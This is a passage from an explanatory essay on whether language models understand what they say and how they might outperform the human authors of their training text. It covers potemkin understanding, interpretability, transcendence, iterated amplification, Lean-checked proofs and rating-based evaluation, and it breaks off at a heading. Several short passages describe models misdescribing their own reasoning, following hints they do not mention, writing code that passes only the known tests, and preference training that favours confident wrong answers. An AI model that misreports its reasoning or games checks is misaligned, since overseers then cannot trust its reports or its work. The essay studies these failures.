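Unlike Searle's room, which never gives a bad answer, Bender and Koller's octopus fails as soon as someone needs help with something new. Their argument is therefore relevant to how reliable an oracle is, and it can be tested against how language models perform, which so far has mostly weakened it. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave useless replies when Bender and Koller asked it how to fend off a bear with sticks, but current chatbots answer the question sensibly.

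Bender and Koller could fairly say that these chatbots differ from the octopus. The octopus overheard two people, while developers train language models on the writing of millions, including a lot about bears. Developers also train many models on pictures and on computer programs that pass or fail their tests. Bender and Koller accepted that such data could supply some of what text alone lacks.

Other replies question whether text leaves out so much of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. People understand "unicorn", for example, without having met one. William Merrill and colleagues proved in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) that a system can learn to reproduce the meanings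 of some simple formal languages by seeing which statements people assert. They also proved that this can fail when an expression's meaning depends on context, as it often does in English. The octopus example is still a reason to expect problems on subjects people have written little about, but it doesn't prove that text can never teach meaning.

### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A model that had learned how words relate to each other but not how to apply them might define a term well and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looks for this pattern and names it after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

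"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if someone accepts the text $x$ as a valid use of a concept and 0 if they don't, and let $f^*$ be the correct version of $f$. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which any person who agrees with $f^*$ on the whole set also agrees with it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with $f^*$ on a keystone but not everywhere. Such a model can pass an exam designed for people while misunderstanding the concept in a way that people do not, so the exam is not a valid test of the model.

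The main experiment used a correct definition as the keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers asked the model to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to produce an example, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

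The models got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. For judging examples, Mancoridis and colleagues give an overall error rate of 0.55, scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time on these questions, so the models were wrong about 27.5% of the time.

Another test checked whether models' answers were consistent. A model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, did so less than 2% of the time. But a model can be consistent without being correct. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time but got 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

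These results show that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether a model of that generation could use the concept. They are weaker evidence that the models misunderstood in ways no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would write a bad one, and the researchers did not report giving people the same test.

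Misunderstanding is also hard to distinguish from carelessness. When Mancoridis and colleagues made their initial test stricter, by requiring models to judge examples correctly as well as define the concept, performance improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model that made random mistakes on one question in twenty would get at least one of the ten wrong about 40% of the time. The models they tested are also old now, and newer ones may well make fewer of these mistakes.

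### What researchers find inside a model

Some researchers examine the computation that produces an answer to try to determine whether the answer reflects understanding. This work, known as interpretability, has found evidence both for and against understanding.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers questions. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model could go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", since the two names often appear together. The researchers found a shortcut of this kind, but also a path with an intermediate step, in which internal activity representing Texas led to "Austin". They changed the model's answer to "Sacramento" by replacing that activity with activity representing California, whereas a list of recorded answers would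 have no intermediate step to change.

The same study shows that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the size of the total and another to work out the last digit, then combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

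Researchers have also looked for world models, internal representations of the situation that a text describes. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could still work out where the pieces were from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit it.

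Other models predict well without a representation of this kind. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model that accurately predicted the orbits of planets. When they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, the forces it gave did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the law that best fit them changed from one sample of planetary systems to another.

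On this evidence, models can contain real intermediate steps and useful maps of their subject, but they also take shortcuts, and we can't tell from a correct answer which produced it. But Lindsey and colleagues studied a simplified copy of the model and found a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried. The Othello and planetary models were small and trained on a single subject, so neither result applies directly to a large chatbot.

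### What someone consulting an oracle needs

Someone who asks an oracle whether two medicines interact needs to know only how often it answers such questions correctly, whether or not it understands pharmacology. Block's machine shows that, at least in principle, a machine can give sensible replies without understanding them. It also shows that a sensible reply may be untrue, because a machine that recorded Aunt Bertha's replies would repeat her opinions about medicines, even if they were wrong.

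A record of past accuracy helps less when a question is unlike those in the record, as many questions of judgement are. In such cases, it helps to ask for an explanation and test it with further questions. If the oracle explains that one medicine slows the liver's breakdown of the other, it should also be able to predict what would change if the patient had liver disease, or had stopped taking the first medicine last week. The octopus, the potemkin results and the planetary model all concern whether success on familiar questions carries over to unfamiliar ones. It often does, but it is hard to predict where it will stop.

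An explanation can hold up under such questions without describing how the oracle reached its answer. A child who learned from Claude 3.5 Haiku to add by carrying the 1 would get sums right. But someone who used the same explanation to predict which sums the model would get wrong could easily be mistaken.

Searle's argument bears most directly on a further question, that of conscious understanding. Searle says his subject is intentionality, the way thoughts are about things, though Shieber mentions Dennett's objection that Searle really means consciousness. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) points out that you could know whether another body has a mind only by being that body. In practice, people judge each other by what they do, which is a form of Turing test, so it can seem unfair to accept behaviour as evidence of a mind in a person but not in a machine.

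Searle replies that people do not judge by behaviour alone. They credit a dog with a mind partly because it has eyes, skin and a nose made of much the same stuff as theirs, and they would reconsider if they learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. A language model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings would probably talk convincingly about feelings whether or not it had any, so passing a Turing test is weak evidence of consciousness. A conscious machine might also be bad at imitating people, so failing the test is no evidence against consciousness.

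### Judgement and having something at stake

Some critics, including Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, have held that a machine could answer accurately and still lack judgement. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not hand certain decisions, such as a judge's or a psychiatrist's, to computers. He reasoned that a computer hasn't lived a human life, with a body and other people to care about, so it can't face human problems in human terms. He allowed that it might sometimes reach the correct decision, but only on grounds that nobody should accept.

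The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction between reckoning and judgement in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). "Reckoning" is his term for the kind of calculation that present AI systems do well. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to the world. Someone with judgement cares whether their description of a situation is true and will give it up if it isn't. Smith argued that AI systems work with descriptions but have no such commitment, because nothing matters to them.

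Even if Smith is right, people can measure a machine's accuracy without settling whether anything matters to it. If a machine and a panel of doctors each predicted which of 1,000 patients would need surgery within a year, people could count the correct predictions without deciding whether the machine cares about the patients. If judgement means reaching sound conclusions, the machine could have better judgement than the doctors, even if it has none in Smith's sense.

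Smith's argument may still help predict where mistakes will occur. A doctor who cares about the patient in the room may notice that the chart belongs to someone else, while a system that only processes charts might analyze the chart very well and miss the mix-up. Researchers could test this by mixing a few wrong charts in with the right ones. Weizenbaum's objection can't be tested this way, because he would have kept the machine out of the courtroom even if its verdicts were correct more often than the judge's.

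## How a model trained on human text can give better answers than its authors

One argument against superhuman judgement is that a system trained to imitate people can at best equal them. Language models learn mostly by predicting what people write, so a model that had learned perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included. By the same reasoning, we shouldn't expect a computer that learned law from judges' writing to give better verdicts than the judges.

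Under certain conditions this ceiling argument is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who answer the same questions. A model learns to imitate their answers perfectly, but doesn't know which expert wrote which. If expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$, the model gives that answer with probability

$$\hat{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

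The model's average score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. If three doctors are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that imitates them is right 60% of the time, so patients would do better to ask the third doctor.

The proof assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, that the model reproduces the mixture of answers faithfully, and that it learns only by imitation. Most ways to exceed the ceiling involve dropping one of these assumptions.

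### Averaging out individual errors

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than its members. Suppose eleven advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has probability

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,11-j} \approx 0.75.$$

With 101 such advisers, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each of the eleven is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, and adding more advisers lowers that figure further. Independence matters too, because if all eleven learned from the same textbook and always agree, their majority is right no more often than any one of them.

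A language model can produce the result of a vote of this kind among the people whose text it learned from. Software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature changes the odds. At temperature $\tau$, the software usually raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the mixture it learned. If three chess moves have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to about 79% and cuts the last to under 1%. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move.

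Zhang and colleagues tested this by training three small language models on games from the chess website Lichess. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models received the moves as text, without a board or the rules. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. They counted a game as lost if the model failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

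The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, and they outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

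The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that 1500-rated players don't differ from 2000-rated players in this way. They found that the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, so a vote had fewer individual errors to remove. A 1500 rating is also far below expert level, and the researchers say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

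### Combining what different people know

People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, and a vote among them will then preserve the mistake. A model can still do better than any of its sources if people mostly write about what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts and facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have already learned.

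They first reproduced the voting result. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, a model trained on their writing was right more than 80% of the time. In Condorcet's example, when advisers were right 40% of the time, the majority was usually wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer and every mistaken adviser chose it. In this experiment, the experts' mistakes were spread over many wrong answers, so the right answer could win with few votes.

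The researchers then divided the facts into 5,000 areas and assigned each expert some of them. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about their own areas. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, the one who is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. This condition can easily fail for a fashionable diet, for example, because enthusiasts may write far more about it than nutritionists do.

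Answering a question that none of the sources could have answered is harder. Suppose one expert knows which town a woman was born in, and another knows who founded that town. Neither can say who founded her birthplace, but a model trained on both experts' writing might be able to. Abreu and colleagues trained a somewhat larger model on separate facts like these, along with 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert knew. The model then correctly answered 34% of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's score only to 37%.

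Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised the model's accuracy to over 60%. Once it had named the town, it only had to recall who founded the town, which one of the experts knew. Similarly, if one paper reported that a medicine blocks an enzyme, and another reported that the body needs that enzyme to break down a second medicine, an oracle might warn of a drug interaction that no pharmacologist had noticed. The experts in this part of the experiment never wrote anything false, but real papers sometimes contain false claims, and an answer that combines claims from two papers is wrong if either claim is false.

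### Predicting text and writing it

In 2023 Yudkowsky raised another objection to the ceiling argument by pointing out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8633 = 89 × 97" in a few seconds. To predict what follows the equals sign, a reader has to factorise 8633, which is harder. A scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to report what happened, but a model has to anticipate the experiment's outcome to predict that section well. Even predicting mistakes can take more skill than making them. For example, a teacher who knows which pupils will forget to carry the 1 is probably better at arithmetic than those pupils.

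One reader objected that the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to how well any real system will do it. People would gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers, but they don't learn to do it. Nobody knows how to factorise the product of two very large primes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and a language model is unlikely to learn this from reading. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake may also be to reproduce the faulty reasoning behind it, which requires no more ability than that of the person who made it.

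Yudkowsky replied that he was only rejecting the claim that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. His critic agreed that this claim was wrong. The penalty for a bad prediction keeps falling as predictions improve, even past human level. But this doesn't show how far past human level any particular model will get, which depends on its size, design and training data.

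Even an excellent predictor can be a poor oracle, because the most likely continuation of a question may be a common mistake. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics. The best model tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions best. Lowering the temperature doesn't help if the misconception is the model's most likely answer.

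Lin and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was less promising than training them to do something other than imitate web text. Later results mostly supported them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before training on human approval, but much better after it. TruthfulQA is a poor measure of current models, since its questions have been public for years and may appear in their training data. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right answer in its multiple-choice version almost 80% of the time without using the questions. The original result is still a good example of how a more capable model can give worse answers.

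### Spending more computation on a question

People usually answer a hard question better after an afternoon's work than after ten seconds. A language model can also improve its answers by using more computation, for example by writing out its reasoning or by answering the same question many times and taking the most common answer. The second method removes the model's random slips but not a misconception that it repeats in most of its attempts.

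The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed building large judgements out of many small ones. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), he and his co-authors call this iterated amplification and intend it for tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or evaluate directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which a person answers a question with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate the result, and the person then uses the improved model to answer harder questions.

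Suppose the model begins about as capable as a person who has ten minutes to think. The person splits a question into five parts, gives each part to the model and spends ten minutes combining the answers. The result contains six ten-minute pieces of thought, and developers train the model to produce it directly. In the next round, each of the five parts gets an answer worth six pieces, so the total, including the person's own ten minutes, is 31. After a third round it is 156 pieces, or 26 hours of thought. The model still learns by imitation, but it now imitates a person with a lot of help, so the limit on how good its answers can be rises with each round.

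The process fails if a question doesn't divide into parts that someone can answer separately. A judge may need to hear all of a witness's testimony to decide whether to believe it, and ten people who each heard a tenth might miss a contradiction. Errors can accumulate too. If all 156 pieces had to be right and each was right 99% of the time, the final answer would be right only about 21% of the time, unless someone caught the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks, which divide neatly into steps. This is encouraging, but weak evidence that the method would work for a legal verdict.

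Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. In September 2026, OpenAI used thousands of agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, to tackle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is whether the equations can break down (Conover, 2026, *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). OpenAI said it ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, that adds up to about a century of work.

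An effort on this scale can succeed even if each attempt is very unlikely to. If one attempt in a thousand worked, 10,000 independent attempts would produce about ten successes and 9,990 failures. But the extra computation would be of little use unless someone could tell them apart.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

On some tasks, a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Because this training rewards success rather than imitation, the model can learn methods that no person has used.

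One common method compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and two attempts pass the check. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes each successful attempt more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which it beat the average, and each failed attempt less likely, in proportion to the 0.25 by which it fell short. If all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore needs some chance of success at the start, which usually comes from its earlier training on human text.

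Chess shows how much the training target matters. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned from the results of games against itself, and by 2017 it had far surpassed Stockfish, which was already stronger than any human player. The imitator that Zhang and colleagues trained on players rated up to 1000 played much better than those players, but it still tended to lose to Stockfish at the weakest setting they used. AlphaZero also searched ahead during play, so its advantage didn't come only from how it learned.

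The method is only as good as the checker. A model rewarded for writing programs that pass ten tests may learn to write one that recognises those ten inputs and returns the expected outputs. Mathematics has an unusually strict checker in Lean, a programming language in which software can verify every step of a proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis had been open since 1859 and was among the statements that Turing's imaginary oracle of 1939 would have settled. The Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" later on and admitted that he wasn't yet expert in the parts it had worked out.

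Within a day, volunteers had checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without having to follow its ideas. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the process. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement. Several separate proof checkers then accepted the proof. Researchers at Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports, and the shorter version also passed independent checks.

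This is strong evidence that a model trained largely on human text can contribute mathematics that the people who wrote that text had not found. The evidence about reinforcement learning is weaker, because the proof doesn't show which part of Claude's training made it possible. The proof also doesn't show that people could not have found one themselves. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

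A proof checker such as Lean confirms only that code proves the statement written in it. A person still has to confirm that this is the statement everyone cares about, and Lean doesn't check any explanation that comes with the code. OpenAI published both a paper and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, but the code can't show that the paper's argument is right.

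### Questions that no program can mark

Suppose a town asks an oracle whether to build a flood barrier. A program could check the cost calculations, and perhaps whether the design meets building regulations. It could not check how the oracle weighs the risk of a rare disaster against closing a school to pay for the barrier. Later events might not show whether the advice was good either, because the barrier may have been a sensible precaution even if no flood comes for thirty years.

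The reinforcement learning that works for mathematics can't be applied directly to the whole of such a question, because nothing reliably marks an answer as a success or a failure. A developer could reward the parts that a program can check, but the model might then get the costs right and neglect the school. The town council also has no equivalent of Lean, which let mathematicians accept Alpöge's proof without trusting Claude. It would have to trust the oracle's judgement or form its own.

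Skill from checkable tasks might still carry over. A model that has learned to look for mistakes in its proofs may also notice when a consultant's report contradicts itself. Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both are guesses, and we can't tell from the Riemann proof which is right. The proof is evidence that a model can build very long chains of exact reasoning, but the town's decision depends more on which facts matter and how much. To train a model on that part of the question, developers need another way to score its answers, and they usually ask people which answer they prefer.

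## What happens when human raters decide which answer is better

Asking someone which of two answers is better, instead of which one a human wrote, removes the Turing test's penalty for knowing more than people do. In the earlier example, cardiologists could answer 90% of a set of questions, and a machine that was always right won only 45% of its one-question Turing tests against them. Suppose the judge now has to pick the better answer, can recognise a correct one, and tosses a coin if both are right or both are wrong. If the machine is right with probability $m$ and the person with probability $h$, the machine's win rate is

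$$W = \frac{1+m-h}{2}.$$

When raters choose the better answer, the machine that is always right wins 55% of the time, and greater accuracy always raises a machine's win rate. But the raters' verdicts are harder to check than those in a Turing test, where the organisers can look up which witness was the machine. There is often no such record of which of two pieces of advice was better.

### The Feigenbaum test

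Edward Feigenbaum spent much of his career on expert systems, programs that aimed to match specialists in narrow fields. He thought Turing's game mostly tested breadth of knowledge, and he wanted to test depth of reasoning. *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) therefore proposed a game between a computer and a member of the US National Academies, with another member from the same field as judge. The judge poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology, and the computer succeeds if the judge in at least one of them can't reliably tell it from the scientist. The players may keep to the jargon of their field, so that a computer doesn't fail because of its everyday English.

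Feigenbaum's judges are experts, but they have to say which player is human. He saw that this produces a paradox, because a computer far beyond the best scientists would be easy to spot. If a mathematician in 2003 had asked both players about the Riemann hypothesis and received a valid proof from one of them, she would have known that player was the machine. The machine would therefore fail Feigenbaum's test, though it would win if the judges had to say whose answers were better.

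### Moral questions

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser had encountered the same problem in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). They described a moral Turing test, in which a judge tries to distinguish a machine from a person by how each talks about right and wrong. Since a judge might recognize the machine because it answers better than people do, they also described a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two is more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. In either version, a machine could pass just by saying what its judges approve of, regardless of how it would act.

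In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI put online Delphi, an early system for answering moral questions, named after the Greek oracle. They trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements, largely from paid workers in the United States. Users typed in a situation and received a short verdict. The verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save your child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please your child. In the researchers' test, raters agreed with 92.1% of Delphi's verdicts, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, an OpenAI model without this training. But users soon found that Delphi would approve of genocide if the question added that it made everybody happy. The test score showed that raters usually agreed with Delphi on the kinds of situation tested, but it gave little indication of how much a change of wording could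 affect the verdicts.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, put both of Allen's questions to the same people about the same answers. The researchers first asked 68 philosophy undergraduates why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer for each. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 answered the same questions. Then 286 American adults compared the ten pairs of answers without knowing that a machine had written half of them. Only seven of the adults guessed that one might have.

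The participants rated GPT-4's answers modestly higher for intelligence, fairness, trustworthiness and several other qualities, though not for compassion. Across the ten pairs, the median participant chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author in three more pairs than the student, and as the more trustworthy in one more. Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked which it was. Four-fifths of the participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original Turing test even though it had passed the comparative one.

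Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognized the machine's answers because they were better, which is Feigenbaum's paradox on a small scale. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to be brief. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style as well. Style could explain much of the difference in ratings, since both sets of answers usually agreed on whether robbery was wrong and differed mostly in wording.

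Undergraduates are also a weak comparison group. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Raters found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should be skeptical of such findings because the column's questions are so difficult.

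If ordinary readers had missed flaws in the machine's reasoning, people trained in ethics should like its advice less. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested this with 20 of Appiah's columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, so that the model couldn't have learned his replies. They also showed GPT-4 one of his columns as an example, to make the styles similar. Without knowing who had written what, members of the public preferred GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, business students 51.3%, and a panel of academics and clergy 55.5%. But the panel had only 11 members, and its result is statistically compatible with a true preference from about 34% to 75%. The study therefore found no sign that experts noticed flaws other readers had missed, but the panel was too small to rule that out.

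In a larger experiment, Meincke and colleagues gave participants the same advice but told only some of them who had written it. Appiah's advice was chosen by 53.2% of those who were told and 46.3% of those who weren't, so the label raised his share by about seven percentage points.

### Professional work

Raters have a more objective basis for judging professional work, because a spreadsheet or a legal memo can contain definite mistakes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test OpenAI built on this idea. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, and a typical task would take an expert seven hours. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the machine's work and a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

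The highest-rated model in that first round was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The model that won most often was not the most accurate one. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and layout carefully, it stopped leaving stray black squares in its documents, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients reasonably care about layout, but accuracy matters more when they need to know whether a contract is enforceable.

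OpenAI has since reported much higher scores, with 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These are the developer's own figures, and they may be approaching the most that the method can show. Two experts who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece is always truly better and that each expert independently picks it with probability $p$. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

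$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.71,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.82$. On this model, even a machine whose work was always better would win only 82% of the time. The real ceiling is probably higher, because experts are likely to disagree mostly about close cases, and OpenAI's figures count ties. Still, a score in the eighties leaves it unclear how often the machine's work is worse and how often the expert is mistaken.

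The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues mention that OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and that xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Each task came with complete instructions and allowed no questions, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the client's problem is. Models that match professionals at such tasks may still fail at much harder ones. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a newer test of fields such as chip design, law and finance, on which the best model scored 12%.

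### Public votes

Expert comparisons are slow and expensive, so many developers also track public votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, which Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, a visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names.

The site turns millions of votes into a ranking with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each model has a rating $R$, and the probability that model A beats model B is

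$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Software finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A leads B by 100 points, A should win $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or about 64%, of its votes against B. A 400-point lead corresponds to about 91%.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval. On the same scale, it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. By the formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol. Astra did better on several of the company's other tests, but it took far fewer steps on each GDPval task, which may explain its lower rating.

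A single rating hides differences between subjects. Suppose three-quarters of visitors ask casual questions and prefer A's answers 90% of the time, while the rest ask medical questions and prefer A's answers only 30% of the time. A then wins 75% of all votes and leads B by about 190 points, yet someone with a medical question should consult B.

Votes also reward presentation. In 2024 the site's operators added terms to the formula to account for differences in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. Length had the largest effect. Once they allowed for style, GPT-4o mini, a small model that wrote long answers, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. This correction can go too far, because extra length sometimes makes an answer more useful.

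Developers have learned to compete for votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, which took second place. The version Meta released to the public came 32nd when the site tested it. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. Picking the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the score even without any tuning. If 27 equally good versions each had a random error of about 10 points in their ratings, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

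### When ratings become the target

Tuning a model for votes uses ratings to change it, and most chatbots go through something similar in training on human approval. That training relies on a reward model, the second model that learns from raters' comparisons to give each answer a score $s$. If the rater preferred answer A, the reward model's penalty is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}\right),$$

which is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls as A's score rises above B's. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again with a different unit, a 100-point lead on the arena's scale being a difference of about 0.58 in score. The main difference is that an arena rates whole models, while a reward model can score an answer that no rater has ever seen.

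If developers push the language model too far towards high scores, it may find strange text that fools the reward model, so they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\beta$ is the weight of this penalty and $p_0(y)$ was the original probability of answer $y$, the best the language model can do is to give each answer a probability proportional to

$$p_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

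When a model is trained on raters' preferences, the exponential can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. Suppose a model gives a correct but hesitant answer 60% of the time and a confident wrong one 40% of the time, and raters prefer the confident one in 60% of comparisons. The difference in score is then $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so that it appears 97% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but it moves in the same direction.

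### Training that made raters worse

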